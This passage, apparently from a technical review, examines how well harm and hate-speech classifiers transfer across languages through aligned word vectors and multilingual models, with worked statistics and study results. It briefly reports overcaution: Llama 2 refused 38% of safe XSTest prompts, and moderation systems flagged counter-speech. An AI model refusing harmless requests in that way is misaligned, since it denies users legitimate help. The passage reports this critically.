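Arango and colleagues therefore trained vectors on tweets found by searching for hateful terms, and used Hurtlex as the seed dictionary. The nearest English word to the Italian *migranti* was "migrants" with general vectors and "illegals" with theirs. This change probably helps to catch abuse, but it could also raise the harm score of an ordinary news report about migration. The method also isn't reliable for every word, since the nearest English word to the Spanish *gitano* (Gypsy) became "portuguese".

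### Averaging over a text

When a text's vector is the average of its word vectors, the error in its score is the average of the words' errors. If the words' errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.5, the text's error has a standard deviation of 0.5/√25 = 0.1 for 25 words and 0.05 for 100 words. This is an advantage over word translation, where each error has its full effect.

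Averaging over a text's words doesn't reduce an error that all the words share. If the map raises every word's score by 0.2, it raises the text's score by 0.2, however long the text is. Such a shift can arise when somebody forgets to centre the vectors, or centres them on the average Wikipedia word when the prompts use a different mix of words.

Shifting every embedding by the same amount leaves the ranking of texts unchanged, so it doesn't affect AUROC. An error in direction is more serious. *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a made-up classifier that tells true claims from false ones by the first coordinate alone. In English, true claims lie at (2, 1) and (2, −1) and false ones at (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), so the classifier separates them perfectly. In Arabic, the same true claims lie at (4, 7) and (6, 7) and the false ones at (4, 3) and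 (6, 3), so both kinds score 4 or 6. Subtracting the Arabic average, (5, 5), changes the scores to −1 and 1, but each kind still has one claim at each score. The classifier separates them again only after the centred points are also rotated a quarter turn clockwise.

Averaging word scores also dilutes the effect of a single harmful word. Suppose a 25-word post contains one slur with a harm score of 5, and every other word scores 0. The post averages 0.2, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.1 flags it. If the map lowers the slur's score to 1, the post averages 0.04 and the classifier misses it, even if the map places the other 24 words perfectly.

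Languages also differ in how much a single word expresses. "I will kill you" is four words in English but one in Swahili, *nitakuua*. If "kill" has a harm score of 4 and the other words have 0, the English sentence averages 1. *Nitakuua* would score 4 if the map placed it next to "kill". Scores in languages like Swahili may therefore be more extreme than in English even when the map is perfect, and a threshold set for English would no longer fit.

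### Missing spellings, negation and intent

The pipeline has to skip any word without a vector. If the slur in the 25-word post has no vector, the post scores 0. Rare grammatical forms can also lack vectors. In the dictionaries that Czarnowska and colleagues built, 25% of French plural commands and 55% of Polish ones did not occur in the Wikipedia text used to train the vectors.

FastText's character sequences help with regular endings but not with deliberate misspellings. They are three to six characters long, including markers for the start and end of a word. The only sequence that "k1ll" shares with "kill" is the final "ll" plus the end marker, which "will" and "hill" also have. If "k1ll" is common in the training text, it gets a useful vector of its own, so training on social media text helps with such misspellings, but improving the map does not.

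Some errors would remain even if R were perfect, because the English classifier makes them too. With averaged vectors, "kill" adds the same amount to "kill a process" as to "kill a person". The classifier can still separate those two requests if "person" also has a high score. If "kill" and "person" each score 3 and the other words score 0, "kill a person" averages 2 and "kill a process" averages 1, so a threshold of 1.5 separates them. But "person to person" also averages 2, so the classifier would wrongly flag it.

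Negation is worse, because no set of word scores can handle it. Consider four texts:

- "kill him" (harmful)
- "do not kill him" (harmless)
- "let him live" (harmless)
- "do not let him live" (harmful)

The classifier subtracts a threshold from each word's harm score and flags a text when the sum of the results is positive. Adding "do not" changes that sum by the same amount in both pairs, but the change has to be negative to correct the first pair and positive to correct the second.

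Vectors that account for word order can in principle avoid this problem, but even large language models have made similar mistakes. For *XSTEST*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Llama 2, with its original instructions, fully refused 38% of them. The researchers attribute this to oversensitivity to certain words. Llama 2 is now old, but the problem persists. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that one system flagged about 65% of counter-speech (posts that object to abuse) and 52% of slurs that the targeted group had reclaimed.

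### The threshold

A filter's threshold matters most when harm is rare. Suppose that an AI system receives 100,000 prompts, of which 500 are harmful. A filter with 80% recall catches 400 of them. If it also flags 5% of the 99,500 harmless prompts, that adds 4,975 false alarms, and its precision is

400 / (400 + 4,975) ≈ 7%

Lowering the false-positive rate to 1% leaves 995 false alarms and raises precision to about 29%, so more than two in three blocked prompts are still harmless.

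This problem is harder to see on most benchmarks, because they contain a far higher share of harmful prompts than real traffic does. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the filter with the 5% false-positive rate would have a precision of 94% and an F1 of 86, compared with an F1 of 14 on the 100,000 prompts.

A shared shift in the scores moves both rates at once. Suppose that the harmful and the harmless scores each follow a bell curve with the same spread, and that the filter starts with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. A shift of 0.68 standard deviations has these effects:

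| Shift in scores | Harmful prompts caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 282 | about 130 | 68% |
| None | 400 | 995 | 29% |
| Up | 468 | about 4,960 | 9% |

The AUROC is 0.99 in all three rows, so reporting only AUROC would hide the difference between a filter that misses nearly half of the harmful prompts and one that raises five thousand false alarms.

Differences of this size are realistic even in multilingual models, which need no map. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) tested models that handle a request automatically if they are confident enough and otherwise pass it on. The confidence threshold that kept errors within 5% ranged from 0.44 to 0.94 across languages, and was 0.52 for English. With the same threshold for all languages, one model handled 59% of requests in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. *Lost in Translation, Not in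 Confidence* (2026) found that when 25 multilingual models switched from English to 13 other languages, confidence fell only half as far as accuracy. A mapped classifier that still returns probabilities near 0 or 1 may therefore be much less accurate than those probabilities suggest.

*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* recommends resetting the threshold with a few hundred labelled examples per language, though for harm probes inside multilingual models, one or two examples of each class often helped. For a harm filter, the examples can't come only from a random sample of traffic. If 0.5% of prompts are harmful, a random sample of 300 contains only one or two of them, so somebody has to search for more or write them.

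### What unlabelled text can show

A developer can measure some of this without labels. If harmful prompts are rare and the filter flags many prompts, nearly all the flags must be false alarms. In the bottom row of the table, the filter flags 5.4% of all prompts. A developer who is confident that at most 0.5% are harmful can infer that false alarms make up at least 4.9% of the traffic, and can raise the threshold until the flagged share looks reasonable. But the flagged share is almost no help in estimating recall, because a filter that flags 1% of prompts could be catching all 500 harmful ones or none.

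The best-known theoretical result on the problem comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Let H be the set of all linear classifiers, and let h be any one of them. Leaving out a term that shrinks as the number of unlabelled texts grows, its error rate in the target language satisfies

error in target ≤ error in English + d/2 + λ

The divergence d measures how differently the two sets of vectors are distributed. It is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the two classifiers disagree with each other on English texts and how often they disagree on mapped target texts. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of English and target error that any single classifier in H can achieve.

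The developer can estimate the divergence from unlabelled text alone by training a classifier to tell English vectors from mapped ones, using equal numbers of each. If this classifier is wrong a fraction e of the time, the estimate is 2(1 − 2e). When the two sets are indistinguishable, e is 0.5 and the estimate is 0. When the classifier is wrong 20% of the time, the estimate is 1.2, and the bound is too loose to be useful because it allows an error rate of 60% or more in the target language.

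Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers are too loose to take literally. Their estimate is also only a lower limit on d, so it can't guarantee anything. It did rank domains sensibly when they trained classifiers on Amazon reviews of one type of product and tested them on clothing reviews. The higher the estimated distance between that product's reviews and the clothing reviews, the more errors the classifier made.

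The bound has two further weaknesses for a harm filter. It covers the total error rate, which is only 0.5% in the example for a filter that never flags anything. The divergence d also changes little when the affected texts are rare. If a faulty map moved all 500 harmful prompts to the harmless side of the boundary, d could rise by no more than 0.01.

The more basic difficulty is λ. Suppose that English texts form two equal clouds, harmful on the right and harmless on the left, and that a faulty map rotates the Swahili space by 180 degrees. The Swahili clouds then lie exactly over the English ones, but with the harmful texts on the left. The divergence is zero, and the classifier mislabels every Swahili text. λ is 1, because any classifier that labels a point correctly for one language mislabels it for the other.

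This matters for MUSE, whose adversarial training reduces the divergence by trying to make the two sets of vectors indistinguishable, without any check on λ. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites an experiment in which a network trained to make two domains look alike had a much higher joint error than a standard pre-trained network. λ also rises if speakers of the two languages disagree about what is harmful, and even a perfect map can't correct for that. Estimating λ requires labels in the target language, and Ben-David and colleagues point out that with enough of these labels, there would be no need to adapt a classifier from elsewhere.

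### Estimating how common harm is

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, show how to get more out of unlabelled data by making a stronger assumption. They assume label shift, meaning that harm may be more or less common in the new language, but harmful texts look the same as before, and so do harmless ones. The filter's recall r and false-positive rate f are then the same as in English, where the developer can measure them. If π is the share of texts that are harmful, the filter flags a share

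q = πr + (1 − π)f

and therefore

π = (q − f)/(r − f)

The developer can measure q without labels. The formula works even if the filter is inaccurate, as long as r and f differ. The developer can then adjust the filter to the new value of π.

A faulty map breaks the assumption because it moves the vectors, which changes r and f. Under the upward shift in the table, the filter flags 5.4% of prompts, but the developer still assumes the English figures of r = 80% and f = 1%. The formula then gives π = (0.054 − 0.01)/0.79 ≈ 5.6%, eleven times the true share. Adjusting the filter for that much harm would make it flag even more prompts, though it already raises five times as many false alarms as it should.

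With the downward shift, the filter flags only 0.4% of prompts, and the estimate is −0.7%. A negative share is impossible, so the developer at least learns that something is wrong.

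## Hate-speech classifiers tested through aligned word vectors

A few researchers have tested the full method on hate speech. They trained a classifier on labelled posts in one language, aligned the word vectors with those of another language, and counted the classifier's errors in the second language. Their work, published from 2019 to 2024, is the most direct evidence on whether the method works. It is now mostly of historical interest, because multilingual models were already replacing the method when most of the papers appeared.

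### From English forum posts to German tweets

Bigoulaeva, Hangya and Fraser (2021), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning for Hate Speech Detection*, trained classifiers on about 10,900 English sentences from Stormfront, a white-nationalist forum, and tested them on 3,532 German tweets. They trained fastText vectors for both languages on news text from 2007 to 2013 and aligned them with MUSE. The German tweets were labelled as abuse of a group, insult, profanity or other. Only the first label matched the English definition of hate speech, so the researchers counted the other three as harmless. That left 773 hateful tweets, or 21.9%.

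One of their classifiers was a linear one that took the average of a tweet's word vectors, as in the pipeline described earlier. The others were neural networks that can use word order: a convolutional network (CNN), which picks out short phrases, and a BiLSTM, which processes the words in both directions. Bigoulaeva, Hangya and colleagues (2022) trained new versions of both networks for *Addressing the Challenges of Cross-Lingual Hate Speech Detection*. The macro-F1 column is the plain average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless tweets:

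| Classifier | Hateful tweets flagged | Harmless tweets flagged | Precision | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 2021 | 55.8% | 54.6% | 22.2% | 44.7 |
| CNN 1, 2021 | 34.4% | 33.9% | 22.2% | 49.3 |
| CNN 2, 2021 | 31.8% | 30.8% | 22.5% | 49.9 |
| BiLSTM 1, 2021 | 26.5% | 26.5% | 21.9% | 49.9 |
| BiLSTM 2, 2021 | 9.2% | 9.3% | 21.7% | 48.4 |
| CNN, 2022 | 67.4% | 66.4% | 21.9% | 40.1 |
| BiLSTM, 2022 | 11.4% | 13.0% | 19.7% | 48.3 |

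These classifiers flagged nearly the same share of hateful tweets as of harmless ones, so their precision was close to the 21.9% that random flagging would give. A different threshold would probably not have helped, because the two shares stayed close whether a classifier flagged a tenth or two thirds of the tweets.

Macro-F1 makes this hard to see. Labelling every tweet harmless gives an F1 of 87.7 for the harmless class and 0 for the hateful class, for a macro-F1 of 43.9. Tossing a coin for each tweet gives about 45.7. None of the seven classifiers reached 50, the score from flagging a random 21.9% of the tweets. Random flagging at that rate scores 50 because the precision and recall for each class equal that class's share of the tweets, and the two shares average 50%.

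The abstracts of both papers nevertheless report good performance, as does the abstract of the later journal version, *Label modification and bootstrapping for zero-shot cross-lingual hate speech detection* (Bigoulaeva, Hangya and colleagues, 2023). The researchers also used 809 labelled German tweets to choose the training settings, which gave the classifiers help that a developer without labels would not have.

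The English labels were good enough to learn from. In an English test, a CNN trained on the same Stormfront sentences flagged 75% of the hateful sentences and 11% of the harmless ones, though the test contained only 63 hateful sentences. The models could also learn to detect German hate speech when trained on German labels. The CNN flagged 38% of the hateful tweets and 11% of the harmless ones, for a macro-F1 of 64.3, and the BiLSTM reached 58.9.

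So the transfer between the two languages failed, but the experiment can't identify the cause. The map may have been poor, and neither the 2021 nor the 2022 paper reports how well it translated words. News text from before 2014 probably also lacks much of the slang and many of the hashtags in the tweets. In addition, 429 of the "harmless" tweets were insults or profanity, which a classifier could easily confuse with hate speech.

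### A multilingual model on a different task

The 2022 paper also tested mBERT, a multilingual model that learned from Wikipedia text in 104 languages and needs no map. Its macro-F1 of 50.5 looks only slightly better than the BiLSTM's 48.3, but the two scores seem to come from different labels. If a classifier catches a share r of the hateful tweets and correctly passes a share h of the harmless ones, its accuracy is

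accuracy = πr + (1 − π)h

where π is the share of tweets that count as hateful. Solving for π gives

π = (h − accuracy)/(h − r)

For the BiLSTM, this is (86.99 − 70.44)/(86.99 − 11.38) = 21.9%, as it should be. For mBERT, it is (93.30 − 66.39)/(93.30 − 14.23) = 34.0%, which is the share of test tweets with any of the three offensive labels, (773 + 381 + 48)/3,532. The mBERT row therefore appears to measure detection of offensive language in general.

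On that broader task, mBERT did better than flagging tweets at random. About 52% of the tweets it flagged were offensive, compared with 34% of all tweets. But it flagged only 14% of the offensive tweets.

### Training on the classifiers' own labels

In both papers, the researchers tried to improve the classifiers by bootstrapping. They ran several transferred classifiers on unlabelled German text, treated the labels that the classifiers agreed on as correct, and trained the classifiers further on those labels. This can only help if the classifiers agree on the right answer more often than they would by chance.

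In 2021, Bigoulaeva and colleagues kept only the tweets on which all four neural networks agreed. The networks labelled 143 of these tweets as hateful, and 30 of the 143 (21.0%) were. This is close to the share of hateful tweets among all those kept, which was 21.6%.

The highest score in the 2021 paper is a macro-F1 of 55.0, from a BiLSTM that the researchers trained further on posts from a German-language Stormfront thread, again with labels from the four networks. This classifier flagged all 773 hateful tweets and all but about seven of the 2,759 harmless ones. Its score is high because the paper calculates macro-F1 as the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. The few tweets that the classifier didn't flag were all harmless, which gave it 100% precision on the harmless class. With the usual formula, its macro-F1 is 18.2.

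When the scores were recalculated in the usual way, the Stormfront posts lowered them for all four networks. Further training on the relabelled tweets raised three scores and lowered one, and the best result was 51.4.

The 2022 version took a majority vote among the CNN, the BiLSTM and mBERT. Of the 76 tweets that the vote labelled hateful, 34 (45%) were actually hateful, against 18% of all the tweets in that comparison. This precision was much better than in 2021, probably thanks to mBERT, but the vote missed the other 573 hateful tweets. Training on these labels raised the BiLSTM's macro-F1 by 0.5 points and mBERT's by 0.7. The CNN stopped flagging anything, which raised its macro-F1 from 40.1 to 43.9. With the Stormfront posts, the BiLSTM gained 0.1 points, mBERT lost 2.5, and the CNN again flagged nothing.

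Bigoulaeva and colleagues also point to individual tweets as signs that the classifiers had learned more than keywords. For example, the vote correctly left unflagged a tweet saying that agitation has never replaced facts or arguments. But the vote left 98% of tweets unflagged, and all four networks in the 2021 paper had wrongly flagged the same tweet.

### English, German and Croatian comments

An earlier master's thesis, *Cross-lingual embeddings for hate speech detection in comments* (Marinšek, 2019), got better results from almost the same English sentences. Marinšek aligned fastText vectors using RCSLS and 5,000 word pairs. His German texts were comments from Facebook pages critical of or hostile to foreigners, and his Croatian texts were reader comments from two news sites. He trained a CNN and a combined BiLSTM-CNN network, and reported the better of the two.

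The test sets contained about equal numbers of hateful and harmless comments. Random flagging would therefore give an F1 of about 0.50, and labelling everything harmless about 0.34. The shares of harmless comments flagged follow from his precision and recall figures, and all the classifiers in the table had training labels only in the first language:

| From → to | Words translated correctly | Hateful comments flagged | Harmless comments flagged | F1 | F1 with mBERT |
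|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English → German | 71% | 45% | 19% | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| German → English | 71% | 63% | 26% | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Croatian → English | 46% | 11% | 2% | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| English → Croatian | 33% | 24% | 13% | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Croatian → German | 28% | 3% | 4% | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| German → Croatian | 12% | 19% | 13% | 0.47 | 0.64 |

Marinšek considers the first two results reasonable and the other four unusable. English to German is the most informative pair because it shows that a classifier trained on Stormfront sentences can transfer to German through aligned vectors. The classifier flagged 57 of 126 hateful comments and 25 of 131 harmless ones. The transfer may have worked because the German comments attacked much the same groups as the Stormfront posts, or because a map fitted to a dictionary was more accurate than the one from MUSE. At the other extreme, the Croatian-to-German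 classifier flagged only nine comments, four of them hateful.

He blames the Croatian failures on poor alignment, partly because mBERT did much better on most of those pairs. But the two methods were trained on different data. For the aligned vectors, he used English and Croatian training sets in which 11% of the texts were hateful. When mBERT got stuck during training on these, he switched it to smaller sets with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. A classifier that has seen few hateful examples tends to flag few texts, however good the alignment is.

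The Croatian-to-English row fits this explanation. The classifier caught 11% of the hateful comments, but 84% of the comments it flagged were hateful. A lower threshold would presumably have caught many more. Word-translation accuracy was also a poor predictor of F1 among the four Croatian pairs. The German-to-Croatian map translated 12% of words correctly, compared with 46% for the Croatian-to-English map, but the German-to-Croatian classifier had a higher F1.

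The dictionaries were another weakness. Marinšek found none between German and Croatian, so he had to link the two languages through English. The Croatian labels were also noisy. For example, the news sites' moderators had marked "hahahaha!" as hate speech because it replied to a hateful comment.

His classifiers also relied partly on labelled comments in the target language, which he used to decide when to stop training. Adding 20 labelled German comments to the English training set raised the share of hateful German comments they caught from 45% to 64%, and F1 from 0.62 to 0.67.

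### Vectors trained on hateful tweets

In the best-known attempt to adapt the method to hate speech, Arango and colleagues trained hate-specific, 100-dimensional word2vec vectors on tweets found with abusive search terms, 30 million in English and 10 million each in Spanish and Italian. They then aligned the spaces with canonical correlation analysis, using more than ten thousand word pairs from HurtLex.

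They compared these vectors with the standard MUSE ones on labelled tweets about immigrants, women and ethnic minorities. The 2021 paper gives F1 scores of 43 to 55 for MUSE and 55 to 64 for the hate-specific vectors. Arango Monnar, Perez Rojas and Polete Labra (2024), in *Cross-lingual hate speech detection using domain-specific word embeddings*, the journal version, leave the MUSE scores as they were but revise the others. These are the 2024 figures:

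| Training language → test language | MUSE | Hate-specific vectors | mBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| English → Spanish | 50.7 | 57.5 | 61.5 |
| Italian → Spanish | 46.2 | 56.3 | 60.2 |
| English → Italian | 55.4 | 60.3 | 58.4 |
| Spanish → Italian | 53.8 | 59.7 | 54.4 |
| Spanish → English | 48.2 | 56.6 | 57.7 |
| Italian → English | 43.3 | 56.3 | 55.3 |
| Average | 49.6 | 57.8 | 57.9 |

MUSE scored between 64 and 70 when the training and test tweets were in the same language. Transfer to another language lowered its score by roughly 9 to 27 points, depending on the pair. If these are macro-F1 scores, as seems likely, MUSE's average score after transfer was no better than the 50 expected from flagging tweets at random at the true rate of hate speech.

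The hate-specific vectors beat MUSE in all six pairs, by an average of 8.2 points in the 2024 figures and 10.0 in the 2021 ones. Part of the gain comes from better vectors for tweets, since the hate-specific vectors also beat MUSE by 2 to 5 points within a single language. The rest probably comes from better alignment of the words that matter for detecting hate speech. But the training text, dictionary and mapping method all changed at once, so it's impossible to tell how much each contributed.

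The vectors matched mBERT's average, a respectable result given that an ordinary computer can train them. In 2021, the hate-specific vectors had the best score in four of the six pairs. In 2024, they led in three, and mBERT beat them in the other three. Arango Monnar and colleagues also tested XLM, another multilingual model, which had the highest score of all (65.4, from Italian to Spanish).

All the scores in the table are somewhat optimistic because, for each pair and each type of vector, the researchers tried up to about a dozen kinds of classifier and reported the best score. The best kind varied from pair to pair, and a developer without labelled tweets in the new language couldn't have known which to pick.

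HurtLex covers about 50 languages, and Arango Monnar and colleagues suggest that others could repeat the procedure for any of them. The dictionary is probably easier to obtain than the tweets, because few low-resource languages have ten million tweets that contain abusive terms.

### Tests that used labels from the target language

In *Deep Learning Models for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, Aluru, Mathew and colleagues (2020) combined MUSE vectors with a neural network in nine languages. They always trained and tested this system in the same language, so its results don't measure transfer through aligned vectors. It did worst of the four systems in almost all cases. With all the German training data, for instance, its macro-F1 was 0.58, compared with 0.77 for translating the posts into English and classifying them with BERT, a language model trained on English text.

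Deshpande, Farris and Kumar (2022), in *Highly Generalizable Models for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, used the same kind of system and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. The system did best in 8 of 11 languages, again with labelled training data in each. They reported weighted F1, which gives the larger class more influence. In their Danish data, 12% of posts were hateful, so labelling every post harmless would score about 0.82, compared with 0.85 for MUSE and 0.81 for mBERT.

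The difference between the metrics can't fully explain the high scores. In German, MUSE reached 0.88, while labelling every post harmless would score about 0.63. But the aligned vectors may have contributed little to these results. Deshpande and colleagues converted the Arabic posts to Latin letters, and vectors trained on ordinary Arabic text would contain hardly any of the resulting words. The system still scored 0.84 in Arabic, so the network presumably learned most of what it needed from the labelled posts.

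They also trained a single classifier on all 11 languages, which gives some indirect evidence about transfer. If aligned vectors let a classifier apply what it learns in one language to the others, joint training should raise scores. With MUSE vectors, scores rose in six languages and fell in five, and the average dropped by 1.4 points. With mBERT, they rose in ten, and the average across all 11 rose by 4.0 points.

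### Missing tests and later methods

None of these transfer tests involved a truly low-resource language. English, German, Spanish and Italian have enormous amounts of text. Croatian is the smallest of the five languages, but Marinšek had more than 30 million Croatian comments, about 104,000 of which moderators had marked as hate speech. He simulated a shortage by using only a few thousand. There seems to be no published test of a hate-speech classifier transferred through aligned word vectors to a language such as Hausa, Amharic or Sinhala. The results would probably be worse than for Croatian, because word vectors are poorer when trained on little text.

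No study seems to have run such a test on harmful requests to an AI system either. Every study used posts or comments from social media, forums or news sites. Harmful requests would probably be harder to classify with averaged word vectors than posts full of slurs.

By 2020, researchers were already moving to models that learn many languages in one shared space. When Aluru and colleagues tested transfer without labels in the target language, they left out MUSE and used mBERT and LASER, a sentence encoder shared by all the languages. LASER did better in six languages and mBERT in three. Researchers also began bootstrapping with the newer models. In *Improving Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Hate Speech Detection with Pseudo-Label Fine-Tuning*, Zia and colleagues used XLM-R to label posts in the target language, then trained a model for that language on those labeled posts.

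The newer models were more convenient but didn't solve the problem. *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages* (2022) still calls transfer without target-language labels "lacking", partly because classifiers miss taboo expressions specific to one language. Its first recommendation is to collect and label data in the target language.

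## Harm that is expressed or labelled differently across languages

Even with a perfect map between the embedding spaces, an English classifier would be wrong wherever Swahili speakers disagree with the people who labelled the English data about what is harmful. It could also fail on kinds of text that the English data lacks.

When a classifier does worse in a new language, the language, the topic or platform, and the labelling rule may all have changed. A better map between embedding spaces can reduce only the effect of the language, which is that people express the same message in other words. Topic and platform matter even within English, where a classifier trained on Wikipedia discussions can fail on tweets. The labelling rule includes both the written definition of harm and the judgement of the people applying it. Most experiments change all three at once, as in the transfer from Stormfront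 to German tweets, where only one of the four German labels matched the English definition.

### Swearing without hatred

Nozza (2021), in *Exposing the limits of Zero-shot Cross-lingual Hate Speech Detection*, trained mBERT classifiers on social media posts in English, Spanish and Italian, with separate datasets for hatred of immigrants and hatred of women. These are some of the macro-F1 scores:

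| Trained on → tested on | Immigrants | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Italian → Italian | 77.7 | 80.8 |
| English → Italian | 59.0 | 44.9 |
| Spanish → Italian | 68.3 | 33.7 |
| Spanish → Spanish | 63.0 | 83.9 |
| English → Spanish | 63.3 | 54.6 |
| Italian → Spanish | 66.6 | 46.3 |

Many of the errors on women came from swear words. Italians use *porca puttana* (literally "pig whore") to express annoyance, as in a harmless tweet asking how anyone can break a washing machine. Of the 1,000 Italian test tweets, 294 contained this phrase or a similar one. The Italian-trained classifier labelled 291 of them correctly, and the transferred classifier only 9. In Spanish, where *puta* ("whore") has a similar use, the Spanish-trained classifier labelled 514 of 627 such tweets correctly, and the transferred classifier 365.

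A better map would not fix this, because *puttana* does mean "whore". English also has harmless swearing, but a classifier can learn to recognise it from English labels. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites a test in which four English systems handled sentences like "That's a great fucking idea" almost perfectly, but correctly passed only 18% to 40% of harmless uses of reclaimed slurs. The suggested reason is that the training data contained plenty of harmless profanity but few reclaimed slurs.

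The Italian figures somewhat overstate the problem. The dataset's tweets came from a keyword search, so these phrases are far more common in it than in ordinary traffic. All 276 test tweets with *porca puttana* were also harmless, so the Italian classifier could score well by treating the phrase as a sign that a tweet is harmless.

When Nozza removed the swear words from the data, the English-to-Italian score rose from 44.9 to 66.2 and the Spanish-to-Italian score from 33.7 to 62.7. These gains closed about three fifths of the gap to the Italian-trained classifier. But the Italian-to-Spanish score rose only from 46.3 to 47.9, so something else must explain most of the failure there. Adding 1% of the Italian training data, about 25 labelled tweets, to the English and Spanish data also raised the Italian score from 44.0 to 66.0.

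The strangest result was on English tweets about immigrants, where the English-trained classifier scored 36.8 and the Italian-trained one scored 63.5. The English-trained classifier had learned to rely on hashtags such as #SendThemBack, which the dataset's creators had used to find tweets.

### Retesting with equal datasets

Montariol, Riabi and Seddah (2022), in *Multilingual Auxiliary Tasks Training*, rebuilt the same datasets so that each had 2,591 posts, split them at random into training and test sets, and averaged five runs. The English-to-English score for immigrants doubled to 72.5, which confirms that the old split had caused the low score. But the English-to-Spanish score fell from 63.3 to 48.5, while the Spanish-trained classifier's score rose from 63.0 to 80.9. Detection of hatred against immigrants had seemed to transfer well into Spanish partly because the original Spanish baseline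 was so low.

They then looked for a way to teach the model about the target language without hate-speech labels there. Their solution was to train XLM-R on hate speech in one language and, at the same time, on other tasks for which all three languages had labelled data. These auxiliary tasks were judging the sentiment of tweets, finding names, and analysing grammar. The table shows the average score after transfer to another language, and how each task changed it:

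| Auxiliary task | Immigrants | Women |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 54.9 |
| Sentiment | +1.4 | −3.9 |
| Names | +1.5 | −2.5 |
| Sentiment and names | +2.5 | −4.7 |
| Grammar | −3.8 | −7.8 |

Classifiers trained in the test language averaged 79.1 for immigrants and 81.1 for women, so the best combination closed about a seventh of the gap for immigrants. For women, the gap was larger and every auxiliary task widened it. The abstract's claim that auxiliary tasks help to bridge the cultural gap is therefore too strong.

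Further training on unlabelled tweets helped more. XLM-T, which is XLM-R trained further on 200 million tweets in over 30 languages, raised the average for women to 61.4 but the average for immigrants only to 62.8. Montariol and colleagues also tested XLM-R on HateCheck, a collection of short test sentences sorted by type. Transfer lowered scores most on sentences with slurs, by 15 points for immigrants and 17 for women.

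### The same posts in six languages

To isolate the effect of language, Glavaš, Karan and Vulić (2020), in *XHATE-999*, had native speakers translate 999 English posts into Albanian, Croatian, German, Russian and Turkish. The posts consist of 600 Wikipedia comments, 300 posts from Twitter and Facebook, and 99 comments on Fox News stories. The translators had to preserve the level of abuse, even if that made the translation less accurate. For example, they were to replace "Hildebeest", a mocking name for Hillary Clinton, with a similar pun or an equally rude ordinary insult. Each translation keeps the label of its English original, so the topic and the labelling rule are the same in every language.

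The English training data came from the same three sources, which allowed Glavaš and colleagues to change the source while keeping the language fixed as well. The two English columns show an English-only model, and the last column shows XLM-R trained on English:

| Test posts | English, same source | English, other sources | Five other languages, same source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 87.8 | 54.8 to 82.6 | 48.8 to 74.6 |
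| Twitter and Facebook | 77.2 | 50.4 to 57.1 | 71.2 to 75.8 |
| Fox News | 70.3 | 44.1 to 62.6 | 54.3 to 62.6 |

For the Twitter and Facebook posts, switching to another source of training data lowered the score by at least 20 points. XLM-R's best English score was 76.0, and switching languages lowered it by at most five points. Language mattered much more for Wikipedia, where XLM-R's best English score was 89.2, but it scored 74.6 in German and only 48.8 in Turkish. The researchers suspect that the classifier had picked up English idioms from its 71,754 Wikipedia training comments. About half of the 999 posts are abusive, so if these are F1 scores for the abusive class, flagging every post would score around 67, which makes the stable scores on the Twitter and Facebook posts less impressive.

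Unlabelled text recovered much of the lost performance on Wikipedia. Training XLM-R further on up to 200,000 random sentences in the target language raised the average for the five languages from 63.6 to 72.2. Choosing sentences that contained words from a short list of abusive terms, translated with Google Translate, raised it to 73.9.

Of the posts that the classifier got right in English but wrong in translation, 90% were abuse that it missed, including idioms such as "bird brain" and deliberate misspellings such as "id1ot". The Italian swear words caused the opposite error, false alarms on harmless posts. XHATE-999 is unlikely to reveal that problem because every post was originally in English, and translators have little reason to add swear words such as *porca puttana* to harmless comments. Glavaš and colleagues also discarded posts that depended on local knowledge. Their test therefore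 isolates the effect of language but probably underestimates the errors a filter would make on posts written by native speakers.

They tried aligned word vectors too but give no scores, and say only that multilingual models did consistently better.

### Fourteen languages and fourteen datasets

The broadest recent comparison is *When Does Hate Transfer?* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026), which trained LLaMA-3-8B separately on hate-speech data in each of 14 languages and tested every version on all 14. Macro-F1 was between 75 and 96 when the training and test languages were the same, 78 for transfer from English to French, and 38 from Chinese to Arabic. Most test sets were about half hateful, so random guessing would score around 50.

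Repeating the experiment with two smaller Gemma models produced the same groups of languages that transfer well to each other, such as Urdu, Hindi and Bengali. Scores for individual language pairs were less stable. Transfer from English to Korean scored 73 with LLaMA-3 but 53 and 57 with the Gemma models.

The results for English as the training language matter most for a filter built from English labels. The table shows Gemma-4 scores, along with those of its instruction-tuned version, which the researchers simply asked to classify the posts:

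| Test language | Asked directly | Trained on English | Trained on the test language |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 78 | 81 | 95 |
| Spanish | 76 | 83 | 92 |
| German | 78 | 73 | 96 |
| Turkish | 58 | 67 | 92 |
| Arabic | 67 | 60 | 93 |
| Korean | 55 | 57 | 81 |
| Malay | 58 | 51 | 79 |
| Average of all 13 | 63.6 | 63.5 | 86.9 |

On average, thousands of English labels did no better than asking the model directly, while labels in the test language added about 23 points.

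Bokaei and colleagues looked for properties that predict which pairs transfer well. Linguistic similarity, based on a database of grammatical and other features, had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the transfer scores. Overlap in the years when the posts were collected had a correlation of 0.35, and difference in dataset size had a correlation of −0.19. Linguistic similarity was the strongest predictor they measured, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

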